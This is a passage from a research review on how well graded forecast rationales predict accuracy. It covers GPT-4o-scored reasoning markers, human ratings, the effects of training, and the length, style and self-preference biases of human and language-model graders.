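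Base rates seem to matter little in this list, even though comparison classes did well in the earlier work. This is probably because the markers overlap. Statistical Reasoning itself gets almost no weight, but a writer who looks up precedents avoids the penalty for Inside View. Only 19% of rationales showed any statistical reasoning, while 77% showed causal reasoning.

The heavy weight on agreement between text and number is a problem because GPT-4o was given the number. A forecaster might argue that talks are almost impossible and then enter 40%. The rationale would get a poor grade for the mismatch, and the forecast would get a poor Brier score if the talks didn't happen. The grade would reflect a real mistake, but nobody could find that mistake by reading the rationale alone. The older programs used only the text, so part of the EQMs' advantage over them may come from access to the forecast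 rather than from better analysis of the prose. Karvetski and colleagues tried six variations of the prompt, but all of them included the probability, so it isn't clear how large that part is.

Some markers may also reveal a forecaster's circumstances. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues estimate that working in a team improved season scores by 0.18. Only someone in a team can earn the credit for agreeing with a teammate, so part of the correlation in the tournament could come from the grader noticing who had teammates.

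### Low grades are more informative than high ones

Higher grades went with better accuracy mainly at the low end of the scale, a pattern that a single correlation doesn't show. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, from worst to best. The first group trailed the crowd by 0.13 Brier points on average, and the third by only 0.04. Accuracy then improved by just 0.01 from the fourth group to the sixth, and by 0.02 from the seventh to the ninth.

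Forecasters showed the same pattern, but it was milder. The season score rose by 0.24 across the bottom three groups, from −0.19 to +0.05, then by 0.12 across the middle three and 0.08 across the top three. High grades separated the better forecasters from the decent ones, but only slightly.

This makes sense if a rationale can reveal a bad forecast in more ways than it can reveal a good one. Readers have reason to doubt a forecast when the forecaster writes that they are going with their gut, or argues for one outcome and bets on the other. A careful rationale gives no such reason, but the forecaster may still lack a piece of information or weigh the evidence slightly wrong, and neither would show in 35 words.

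Grades are therefore more useful for some jobs than for others. Someone with a thousand volunteers could use them to drop the weakest few hundred. They would help less in deciding which of two respected experts to trust about the world in 2050, because both experts write competent rationales and grades are least informative at that end of the scale. The 67% figure would probably be too optimistic for that choice.

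### Grades against track records

Readers deciding whom to trust may have other clues, such as a forecaster's accuracy last year. Karvetski and colleagues compared several such clues by using one season to predict the next. They fitted the EQM weights to the earlier season and applied them to rationales from the later one, for 990 cases in which a forecaster was active in both. The table shows each clue's average correlation with accuracy over three pairs of seasons, and the last column converts the forecaster figures into odds with the formula above.

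| Clue | Single forecast | Forecaster | Odds of picking the better of two forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 | 75% |
| Average size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 | 69% |
| EQM composite | 0.16 | 0.55 | 69% |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Older text analysis | 0.05 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 | 60% |

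A rationale's grade predicted the accuracy of a single forecast better than the other available measures, though none predicted it well. A track record was clearly better than a grade at predicting how accurate a forecaster would be. Grades did about as well as the size of a forecaster's updates, since accurate forecasters tend to change their minds often and in small steps. Measuring updates requires repeated forecasts on the same question, and a track record requires resolved questions, so a grade is more useful when a forecaster is new.

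The forecaster figures in this comparison are probably all somewhat inflated. The researchers multiplied each person's season score by the share of questions they had answered, which counts every skipped question as an average performance. A person with a score of +0.4 who answered half the questions gets +0.2. Keenness tends to persist, so any predictor that reflects it will look better on this measure. The EQM formula also used the number of questions answered as an input, so the 0.55 does not come from the text alone.

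Atanasov and Himmelstein review studies in which past accuracy on Brier-based measures correlated at 0.36 to 0.75 with accuracy on other questions. The correlations were 0.14 to 0.28 for tests of cognitive reflection, which pose problems whose obvious answer is wrong, and 0.10 to 0.20 for tests of political knowledge. The studies differ too much in design for exact rankings, but a correlation near 0.5 would put the EQM composite well above most measures that don't require known outcomes. One of the strongest of those measures is closeness to the crowd's forecast, which correlated at about 0.44 with accuracy on new questions.

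Karvetski and colleagues looked at each clue separately, so their comparison doesn't show how much a grade would add to a forecaster's track record.

They tested whether the clues could improve a crowd's combined forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the ten or twenty that ranked highest on a given clue, and compared their mean or median with that of all thirty. Choosing people by past accuracy or by their average EQM grade gave the clearest improvements. Choosing forecasts by the grades of their own rationales helped little, especially with the median, even though that grade had best predicted the accuracy of single forecasts.

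Grades for single rationales are good at finding outliers with terrible rationales but poor at choosing among the other forecasts, so removing badly graded forecasts tends to change a mean more than a median. Suppose five people forecast 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 60%, and the last has a terrible rationale. Removing that forecast cuts the mean from 17.2% to 6.5%, but the median only from 7% to 6.5%, because the outlier already had little effect on the median.

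People's average grades would probably help less in the early months of a live tournament than they did in the study, because there would be fewer rationales to average. The researchers averaged each person's grades over the whole season, including grades for rationales written after the forecasts in question.

### Could the grader have remembered the answers?

All the EQM results so far come from the 2011–2015 tournament, and GPT-4o was trained on text up to October 2023, which could have included the outcomes of almost all the questions. When it graded the 2% forecast on six-party talks, it was given the question, the date and the number, and it may have retained from training that the talks never resumed. If such information led it to give slightly higher grades to forecasts that turned out well, the correlation would reflect hindsight.

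Karvetski and colleagues tested this on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment on teams, using only those that people made alone before any contact with a team. The questions resolved in the summer of 2025, well after the model's training data ended. The researchers used the weights from the old tournament without refitting them. The final sample had 42,809 rationales, and 2,221 people with at least ten each.

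Participants in this experiment estimated quantities. For each one they gave a median and two other values, one that they thought the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below and one with a 75% chance. The scoring rule charges for misses in either direction, at different rates. For a value q that the forecaster expects the outcome to fall below with probability α,

loss = α × (outcome − q) if the outcome is higher than q

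loss = (1 − α) × (q − outcome) if it is lower

If a forecaster's 75% value is 100 and the outcome is 120, the loss is 0.75 × 20 = 15. If the outcome is 80, the loss is only 0.25 × 20 = 5, because the forecaster thought the outcome would probably be below 100. The researchers averaged each forecaster's losses over the three values, then ranked the forecasters on each question so that a question about billions of dollars would not outweigh one about percentages.

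The composite's correlation with accuracy was 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, only slightly below the 0.19 and 0.51 in the old tournament. At these correlations, the higher-scoring of two forecasts would be more accurate about 55% of the time, and the higher-scoring of two forecasters about 65% of the time. Human ratings of the same rationales did a little better on single forecasts and worse on forecasters. Memory of the outcomes cannot explain this result, and neither can the influence of teammates, since the forecasters had not yet met any. The weights were fitted to yes-or-no questions in geopolitics, so it is also impressive that they worked so well on estimates of quantities made by different people a decade later.

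The asymmetry appeared again and was stronger. On a scale from 0 for the least accurate person on a question to 1 for the most accurate, forecasters' average rank rose by 0.10 across the three lowest-graded groups, by 0.02 across the middle three, and by 0.01 across the top three, an increase indistinguishable from zero.

The new test also has limits. The grader still saw the numbers as well as the text. It had only 24 questions, all resolved in the same summer, so one surprise in the economy could have helped or hurt many forecasts at once. Having thousands of forecasters does not make up for this, because they were all predicting the same few events.

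### Skill, effort or method?

Grades could correlate with accuracy for several reasons. Clever, well-informed people may write and forecast well, with neither skill causing the other. People who put more effort into a question may produce both a fuller rationale and a more accurate forecast. Or the reasoning itself may improve the forecast, as when a forecaster looks up how often stalled talks have resumed and lowers the estimate from 20% to 2%.

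Someone who only wants to pick good forecasters can use the correlation without knowing its cause, but only while circumstances stay the same. If grades mostly reflect effort, for example, they will be less useful wherever people can produce a thorough rationale without effort. Training people to write better rationales will improve their forecasts only if better reasoning is part of the cause.

There is good evidence that effort plays some part. Forecasters who returned to their questions more often were more accurate, and Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.30 between accuracy and time spent deliberating. The most obvious sign of effort in the text is its length. Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasters who usually wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.24), but that the length of a single rationale had almost no correlation with the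 accuracy of that forecast (less than 0.01). This fits a lasting difference between people better than it fits extra work on a particular question, though length is a crude measure of work.

Differences between people cannot fully explain why grades predict accuracy either. In the season-by-season comparison, the grade of a forecast's own rationale predicted its accuracy better (r = 0.16) than the writer's average grade did (r = 0.11). So some of the grade's predictive power comes from the particular rationale, or from the number the grader saw beside it.

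Zong and colleagues compared each analyst's earnings forecasts with others by the same analyst, which seems to make for a cleaner test. Their models picked out the more accurate forecasts between 55% and 71% of the time, depending on the model and the sample. But the text may have revealed which companies were in trouble and so hard to predict, and a model could have learned to recognise that instead of weak reasoning by the analyst. The researchers divided each error by the company's actual earnings, which produces enormous errors when earnings are close to zero. One analyst predicted $1.63 a share for the chemicals company Olin, which then reported a loss of one cent, an error of 164 times the actual figure. Reports on struggling companies naturally contain more bad news, and the text of the less accurate forecasts did contain more negative words.

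An experiment can separate these explanations better than a correlation can. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability, which covered comparison classes, averaging several estimates, and common errors such as overconfidence. In an appendix, Karvetski and colleagues compare 214 newcomers who received the training with 199 who did not.

Trained forecasters averaged 42.5 words per rationale, compared with 29.0 for untrained forecasters. After adjusting for length and for the number of markers tested, the researchers found that training clearly increased five markers: Statistical Reasoning, Statistical Causal Blend, Best Practices, Fact Based, and News or Data Easily Accessible. These are close to what the course taught. The researchers take this as reassurance that the markers measure more than engagement or effort, which seems fair for these five.

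The training did not improve accuracy. The average season score was −0.12 with training and −0.13 without. The trained group scored better in the tournament's second season, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared in the next two seasons.

These five markers contribute little or nothing to the grade. Statistical Reasoning has a weight of +0.001 in both formulas, and the other four have no weight. The experiment therefore shows little about the most predictive markers, so it doesn't establish that raising a forecaster's grade does nothing for accuracy. The reassurance about effort is weaker for the same reason.

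Training also made rationales longer, and a grader would see them without any adjustment for length. Without that adjustment, training also significantly changed Simplification Bias and a marker for vague generalities, both of which lower a forecaster's composite score. The trained group may therefore have earned better grades overall with no visible gain in accuracy. This is a guess, because the researchers tested the markers one at a time and did not compare the two groups' composite scores.

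The experiment also had only about 200 people in each group, so it would miss an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations more than half the time. Other analyses suggest that training does help. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, using data on more of the tournament's forecasters, estimated that training improved season scores by 0.09, about half the benefit of working in a team. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a later tournament in which people who chose to complete a training course did better than those who declined, and the researchers attributed most of the difference to the course. Training may well improve accuracy by an amount too small to detect with 413 people, although that sample was large enough to detect the change in their writing.

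## What do human graders reward?

Most people who read a forecast rationale have no scoring formula, so they form an impression, which affects how far they trust the forecast. They are poor at judging a single forecast by its rationale, but noticeably better at judging forecasters if you average the ratings they give over many rationales. They favour long rationales with plenty of facts and barely penalise overconfidence.

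### Ratings and accuracy in the tournament

The most detailed evidence comes from the CHAMPS KNOW ratings that forecasters on a parallel platform gave in the last season of the 2011–2015 tournament. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales and compared each rationale's average rating with its EQM composite, using weights fitted to the three earlier seasons.

The average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, while the EQM composite reached 0.23 on the same rationales. At 0.07, the better-rated of two forecasts is more accurate about 52% of the time. The little information in the ratings was at the bottom of the scale. Forecasts in the lowest-rated ninth were 0.10 Brier points worse than the crowd, and those in the third-lowest ninth were 0.05 worse. Within the middle and top thirds, higher-rated forecasts were not detectably more accurate.

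Ratings were much better at identifying accurate forecasters. Among the 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, a person's average rating correlated at 0.40 with their accuracy over the season, compared with 0.50 for the EQM composite. That gap could be chance (p = 0.097). Among all 409 forecasters with at least one rated rationale, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.42, a wider gap that is very unlikely to be chance.

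The raters judged usefulness and use of the checklist, not forecast accuracy, which is what these correlations test. A rater could properly give a 5 to a thorough argument for the wrong answer. The low correlation for single forecasts therefore partly reflects the checklist.

### What moved the ratings

The ratings were far easier to predict than accuracy. A formula using EQM scores and length had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings, and length alone had a correlation of 0.62. (The researchers measured length by the square root of the word count, so going from 20 words to 40 counts for more than going from 200 to 220.) In the same sample, length had a correlation of −0.03 with accuracy. Fact Based was the only marker that correlated with the ratings about as strongly as length did, at 0.64. Raters also liked citations of easily found news.

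Human graders mostly rewarded features associated with accuracy and penalized those associated with inaccuracy. They gave higher ratings to concrete reasoning and attention to timing, and lower ratings to gut feeling, vague generalities and one-sided evidence. But they misjudged how much each feature mattered. When Karvetski and colleagues estimated each feature's contribution with the others held constant, the weights that predicted ratings were almost uncorrelated with the weights that predicted accuracy (r = 0.06).

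Extreme Confidence, the marker for writers who state that something "will" or "will not" happen, shows the mismatch best. It had the largest weight of any feature in predicting accuracy, and that weight was negative, but its weight in predicting ratings was near zero. Raters could not see that a forecaster had entered 99%, but they could read the confident wording.

The taste for length is easy to blame for the low correlation, but it explains only some of it. If r(rating, accuracy) is 0.07, r(rating, length) is 0.62 and r(length, accuracy) is −0.03, then the correlation that remains after removing from each rating the part that length predicts is

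(0.07 + 0.62 × 0.03) / √(1 − 0.62²) = 0.11

Correcting for length would help, but the ratings would still be at about half the EQM figure. The bias toward long rationales also does less harm when the aim is to judge people, because forecasters who usually write more are somewhat more accurate, so the bias tends to favor better forecasters.

### Do raters agree with each other?

Individual raters often disagreed. Karvetski and colleagues examined 850 pairs of raters who had at least 100 rationales in common, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

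kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.24 on the five-point scale, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Raw percentages can make agreement look stronger than it is. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, ratings above 3 and the rest, pairs agreed 68.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 64%.

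GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.56 on whether EQM markers were present. Spotting markers is easier than rating overall quality, so this doesn't show that models judge quality more consistently than people do. Two readers can agree that a rationale mentions the deadline and still disagree about whether it is good. A proper comparison would have people score the markers, or have both models give one overall rating.

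Disagreement can't explain why the ratings tracked accuracy so poorly, because the researchers used averages. The correlation between two raters was 0.33, and each rationale had about 11 ratings. By the same formula that gives the reliability of a forecaster's average score, the reliability of an average of 11 ratings is

11 × 0.33 / (1 + 10 × 0.33) = 0.84

Removing the remaining noise from the ratings would raise their correlation with accuracy from 0.07 to only 0.07/√0.84, or about 0.08. Even if every rationale had just three ratings, the corrected figure would be 0.09. The raters as a group had a fairly stable opinion of each rationale that had little to do with the forecast's accuracy. On the same assumptions, a single person's rating would correlate with accuracy at only about 0.04.

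### Persuading readers and helping them

A rationale might also be valuable because it improves its readers' forecasts, regardless of how accurate the writer's own forecasts are. *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) tested this with the same exchange of rationales between platforms. Readers could revise their own forecasts immediately after rating a rationale, so the researchers could measure both its influence (how often readers revised) and its benefit (whether the revisions brought readers closer to the truth).

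Readers changed their minds more often after rationales they rated highly, but those rationales were no more likely to improve their forecasts. Ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with influence and 0.01 with benefit, and influence and benefit were almost unrelated to each other, at 0.06. Length followed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.59 with ratings, 0.24 with influence and 0.02 with benefit.

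Benefit is a noisy measure, so the 0.01 is less damning than it looks. The researchers recorded only whether accuracy rose or fell, and many rationales had prompted just one revision. Still, the text contained some information about benefit. In a test on 500 rationales that had each prompted more than three revisions, a model using words, grammar and topics predicted benefit with a correlation of 0.21.

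Schwartz and colleagues also compared the language of rationales that readers rated highly with that of rationales that improved readers' forecasts, holding length constant. Highly rated rationales had more references to news articles, and more numbers, quotations and parentheses. Helpful ones used words such as "no" and "unlikely" more often, as well as conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas". The conjunctions fit the earlier evidence that accurate forecasters weigh conflicting considerations. The negative words may simply reflect how rarely the events in a tournament happen. If most never do, almost any argument that lowers a reader's forecast will tend to improve it.

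Graders had some reason to prefer long comments. The researchers note that the writers had no strong incentive to write at length, so a long comment probably indicated thoroughness, though not that the comment would help.

### Well-regarded intelligence reports

Professional analysts put far more work into a report than tournament forecasters put into a comment, and they write for professional readers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, studied 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports with a reputation for high quality. Each report gave the joint view of analysts from several agencies who were among the most expert on its topic. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. Stastny and Lehner compared these estimates with an internal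 prediction market, where intelligence staff traded points on the same events and the price served as a joint forecast.

The probabilities that readers took from the reports missed the outcome by 0.416 on average, where a forecast of 70% misses by 0.30 if the event happens. The market's probabilities were closer, with an average miss of 0.302, and so were the readers' own guesses before they opened the reports, at 0.371. Readers took the reports to give 29 of the events a chance of roughly 60% or more, but only 11 of those happened.

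Market traders had fresher information, because the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports were published. That doesn't seem to be the main reason for their lead, which was largest where the delay was shortest. A more serious problem is that readers had to turn the reports' words into probabilities. Two or more readers assessed 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those their estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points. The readers' own opinions also influenced their estimates to some extent. Some of the error may therefore come from the readers rather than the reports, although a minister who reads "we cannot rule out" also has to interpret it.

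The results show that a report can have expert authors, careful review and the respect of colleagues, and still make forecasts that are worse than an informed reader's first guess. They can't show whether well-regarded reports are more accurate than poorly regarded ones, because every report in the study had a good reputation.

Reading the reports did not reliably improve the readers' forecasts either. Afterwards, 113 of their personal forecasts were more accurate and 91 were less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 153 changes towards what readers thought the report implied, 72 were improvements, compared with 32 of the 37 changes away from it. Stastny and Lehner conclude that readers learned something from the analysis even as they rejected its forecast.

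That would be encouraging for anyone who values rationales, but in many of the 37 cases the readers may just have been responding to recent news. They also estimated what each report implied in light of events since its publication, and only 9 of their changes went against that estimate. With only five readers, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

### Better results in 2025

Human ratings look better in Team Dynamics, the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment on teams, where participants rated the helpfulness of one another's rationales. The table compares the results Karvetski and colleagues report for this experiment with those from the tournament, and again converts each correlation into the odds of picking the better of two.

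| Data | Human rating | EQM composite | Odds with human rating | Odds with EQMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecast | 0.07 | 0.23 | 52% | 57% |
| Tournament, forecaster | 0.40 | 0.50 | 63% | 67% |
| Team Dynamics, single forecast | 0.19 | 0.16 | 56% | 55% |
| Team Dynamics, forecaster | 0.33 | 0.46 | 61% | 65% |

The human lead on single forecasts is small but statistically clear, and so is the EQM lead on forecasters.

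The raters' preferences had not changed much. Length correlated with the new ratings at 0.53, more strongly than any single marker did, and the predictions of a formula fitted to the tournament's ratings correlated with the new ones at 0.54. Something else must have made those preferences a better guide to accuracy.

The type of question may partly explain this. Team Dynamics asked for quantities, and a forecaster who looks up the latest figure before estimating next month's has a large advantage over one who doesn't. Raters who like facts would reward a rationale that includes that figure. Facts may help less with a question about whether a government will fall, where everyone has read the same news and the difficulty is interpreting it.

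The accuracy measure also changed, probably to the raters' benefit. In the tournament, accuracy was a forecast's lead over the crowd in Brier points, so a few confident forecasts that went badly wrong carried a lot of weight. EQMs were good at catching those. The ninth of forecasts that EQMs graded lowest trailed the crowd by 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the ninth that raters scored lowest. In Team Dynamics, accuracy was a forecaster's rank on each question, which limits how much a terrible forecast can count.

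Selection may also have mattered. In the tournament, writers chose which of their comments to flag as potentially useful to others, and raters saw only those. The flagged comments averaged 133 words, compared with 60 in the main sample. If writers held back comments that any reader would find useless, the comments raters saw would have varied less in usefulness. This would have weakened the EQM composite less, because it also measures other things.

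None of this explains why people fell behind again when the task was to judge forecasters. Raters may respond to something specific to the question, such as a fact they had missed. That would help them judge that forecast but would reveal little about the writer's other forecasts. EQMs describe habits, which carry over from one question to the next. The EQMs also had a separate formula for each task, while the raters gave a single number that was used for both.

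In Team Dynamics, human ratings also continued to separate better single forecasts from worse ones in the middle and at the top of the scale, where EQMs barely did. The gains were small, about 0.03 where 0 is last place and 1 is first, but they occurred in the range where a reader has to choose between two competent rationales.

### What a fair comparison would need

The tournament comparison between human raters and GPT-4o was unequal because only GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability. Suppose two forecasters write the same paragraph about why talks are very unlikely to resume, but one enters 3% and the other enters 30%. If the talks don't resume, their Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.09. A human rater has no reason to rate the two paragraphs differently, but GPT-4o can mark down the 30% forecast because it doesn't fit the argument.

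Agreement between a rationale's text and its numerical forecast counts heavily in the EQM composite, so some of the gap between 0.07 and 0.23 probably reflects what the graders knew rather than how well they read. Karvetski and colleagues do not report whether the Team Dynamics raters saw the forecasts. If they did, that could be another reason these raters performed better.

The researchers also derived the EQM weights from past outcomes but used the human ratings unadjusted. The raters had no chance to learn that length was misleading them, and no formula corrected for it.

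A fair test would give people and models the same rationales, once with the probability and once without. It would ask both the same question, such as how likely the forecast is to beat the crowd, and would either fit both sets of scores to earlier outcomes or leave both unadjusted. It would also need a baseline that uses only the probability, because only the improvement over that baseline would show what the rationale contributes. People whose forecasts stay close to the crowd's tend to be more accurate, so a grader who sees the probability can do fairly well without reading the rationale.

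Forecasts about scientific replication could supply some of the material. A finding replicates if another team repeats the study and gets a statistically significant result in the same direction. In the repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne, small groups estimate the probability that published findings will replicate and write their reasons. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), 25 participants assessed 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences whose replication results the researchers already knew. Participants gave a probability and their reasons, discussed them in groups of five, then gave a final probability. The average forecast was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings.

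Three trained analysts recorded and counted the kinds of reason each participant gave, such as the size of the effect or the reputation of the field. Nobody rated the quality of the reasoning. Participants who gave a wider range of reasons were more accurate. Wintle and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because they had not planned the analysis. The result comes from only 25 people, who made their final forecasts after group discussion. People who write more will also usually mention more reasons.

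The analysts trained on a shared codebook, compared their early work and coded everything a second time. The researchers then dropped the categories on which the analysts still disagreed too much. The tournament's raters had only a checklist and a five-point scale. Training people to answer narrow questions may produce more consistent grades than asking them for an overall impression.

A much larger dataset from the project, *repliCATS-SCORE*, contains individual probabilities and written reasons for 4,000 published claims. Other researchers are free to use it and could grade the reasons with and without the probabilities, but few outcomes are available. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compared the project's group forecasts with those of a prediction market, using 37 replications that were large enough to give a reliable answer.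 Both methods had about a 76% chance of ranking a finding that replicated above one that did not. The groups discussed their reasons and still did no better than the market, but only a large difference would have been detectable with 37 outcomes. A comparison of graders on the same findings would have the same limit.

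## Are graders swayed by fluent machine prose?

Human graders like long, fact-filled rationales, and a language model can write one for any probability within seconds. Both human and model graders respond to features of such text that are unrelated to whether it is right. The evidence is strongest that people follow a prediction more often when a machine explains it, and that model graders favour text from their own model. Evidence is now mixed for the older concern that model graders prefer longer answers.

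Four distinct biases can affect a grader's scores. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a coup and offers one good argument, about unpaid soldiers. A grader has a length bias if the score rises when the forecaster makes the same point in twice as many words. A grader has a style bias if the score rises when the forecaster changes "soldiers may be unhappy" to "soldiers are clearly furious", or just polishes the sentences, without adding evidence. Self-preference is a model grader's tendency to score its own or related models' text too highly. The halo effect can occur when a rubric has several criteria, and a grader's opinion on one affects the scores for others. For example, a grader who likes the argument about pay might also give high marks for sourcing and for handling uncertainty, although the rationale cites nothing and never mentions uncertainty.

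### How machine explanations move people

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had GPT-4o argue for and against 200 answers to common-sense questions, half right and half wrong. The arguments only described circumstances in which an answer might or might not hold, and contained no new evidence. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and GPT-4o's argument for "bedroom" is that bedrooms are private and quiet. People and 17 language models then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), giving 3,000 human ratings and 13,600 model ratings.

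People who read an argument for a wrong answer rated that answer almost half a point higher than people who read no argument. An argument for a right answer lowered that answer's rating, by 0.26 points in one set of questions and 0.44 in the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers begin to doubt an obvious answer when someone bothers to argue that it is plausible. Together, these changes shrank the gap between right and wrong answers from 1.76 points to 1.03 in the first set and from 1.94 to 1.05 in the second. The language models rated both kinds of answer higher after reading an argument, but the wrong ones rose more, so their gap shrank too.

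Showing people the arguments on both sides did not solve the problem. Right answers still lost about 0.7 points, while wrong answers stayed roughly where they had been. A rationale that presents both sides may still leave readers worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

Those participants were judging common-sense answers, though, not forecasts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to forecasting by asking 320 people to predict facts about real individuals, such as whether a student had passed a course. A quarter saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and the rest also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

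The explanations made no detectable difference to people's accuracy (p = 0.44). But people who read a neutral explanation followed GPT-4o's prediction significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. In an unplanned analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive style had a weaker effect, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. The stronger effect of the neutral style is a concern for forecasting, where machine rationales will usually sound measured.

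Participants did no better with explanations even though they also learned after every case whether they had been right, feedback that readers of a forecast about 2050 do not get.

Neither experiment included explanations by people, so neither shows that machine prose sways readers more than human prose does. A direct test would have people grade a mix of human and machine forecast rationales without knowing who wrote each one. No one appears to have published such a test. Yang and colleagues hid the models' identities when they asked people to check the scores of 170 rationales in Prophet Arena, but machines had written all of them.

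### Length and confident wording

Model graders used to clearly favor long answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested for this preference in 21 models, including several released in 2026. The models compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a standard collection of chatbot answers with human votes on which is better. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every model.

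That is good news, but the figures look almost too small, since chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 across MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons. It is safer to read the results as showing no visible length bias in this test than as precise measurements. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of grading instructions and warn against assuming that the result holds for others. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, also from 2026, reports that three of the four graders it examined had a length bias.

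*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical study in which model graders preferred AI-written answers to human ones, mostly because of their length and wording. Long answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

The closest case to long-range forecasting comes from finance, where investors also have to judge a rationale before they know how the decision turned out. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had four AI systems make 1,000 trading decisions and explain them. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then graded the explanations on a five-point scale. The researchers added 50 explanations that were wordy, confident and wrong, and 50 that were correct and at most 60 words.

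| Explanations | Number | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 4.35 |
| Wordy, confident and wrong | 50 | 1.44 |
| Short and correct | 50 | 1.54 |

The graders gave confident nonsense low grades, but they gave almost the same grades to short, correct explanations, which received a penalty of 2.81 points. Most rationales in the 2011–2015 forecasting tournament were also under 60 words, so a similar penalty could put human forecasters' grades far below those of machines.

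Chang and colleagues' own data make it hard to believe that the penalty comes from a threshold near 60 words, as they claim. About 84% of the ordinary explanations by Google's Gemini were also under 60 words, yet Gemini's average score differed by only 0.009 points from that of GPT-5.5, which rarely wrote so briefly. If shortness alone lowered scores by 2.81 points, Gemini's average would have been more than two points below GPT-5.5's.

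The short, correct explanations more likely lost marks because they left out content. The researchers had asked for no hedging in them, but the rubric had a criterion for handling uncertainty and others for risk and position size. An explanation that left these out would lose marks at any length. In forecasting, a rubric with many criteria likewise favours whoever mentions everything, so it would favour a language model that does this by habit over a busy expert who gives one decisive argument.

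Graders could recognise the errors in the wordy explanations. Overconfidence is harder to catch when a claim is merely stronger than its evidence. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made small edits to scientific claims and had people decide whether each edit changed how well the evidence supported the claim. Seven model graders then assessed the original and edited claims.

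The graders kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit made no difference to the correct verdict, but changed it only 32% of the time when they should have. They noticed edits that made a claim broader 12 percentage points more often than edits that made it firmer. For example, if a study of one river basin found that a method "may" improve predictions, a grader would be more likely to object to extending the claim to all basins than to saying the method "substantially and consistently" improved predictions in that basin.

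This is a failure to notice confidence rather than a preference for it. It still matters for grading rationales, because wording that treats an outcome as certain was one of the best signs of a bad forecast in the tournament.

### Favouring one's own model

If GPT-4o gives its own answers the highest scores, they may simply be the best answers. Comparing GPT-4o's scores with human scores for the same answers doesn't settle the matter either, because GPT-4o may be generous to everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, combine the two comparisons in a regression. Leaving out terms for the overall average and for differences between rating criteria, it is

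grader's score = δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + error

Here δ is the grader's general leniency and β measures how closely its scores follow human ones. "Own" is 1 if the grader wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the bonus it gives its own answers. "Family" is 1 if another model in the same developer's line wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so λ is the bonus it gives answers from related models. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the grader will give 0.4 to one from an unrelated model and 0.65 to one it wrote itself.

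The researchers had nine models answer 596 prompts and grade all the answers, and had three trained people rate each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and both the GPT and Claude families favoured answers from models in the same family. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and a small Llama model graded its own answers more harshly than others. Favoured answers gained about 0.02 on a scale that runs up to 1. That difference matters because average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1, and a gap of 0.02 separated GPT-4o from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

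These data are from November 2024. For newer models, Ansari and colleagues used a method that needs no human scores. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the author's own model

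If a model ranks its own answer third and the other graders rank it fifth on average, its self-preference score is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between +0.53 and +0.62. Places in a ranking and points on a scale are not directly comparable, because a tiny increase in points can move an answer up several places when scores are close.

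This can happen even if graders don't recognise their own work. Models tend to prefer text that they find predictable, and a model's own writing is predictable to it. A model also brings the same beliefs to forecasting and grading. If it wrongly believes that a country's army is loyal, it may base a forecast on that belief and then judge the forecast well reasoned when grading it. The calculation shows favouritism but doesn't prove that the favoured answer is worse, since the other graders could be wrong. Still, a model is poorly suited to catching mistakes in its own forecasts, which a grader is supposed to do.

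### One impression in every box

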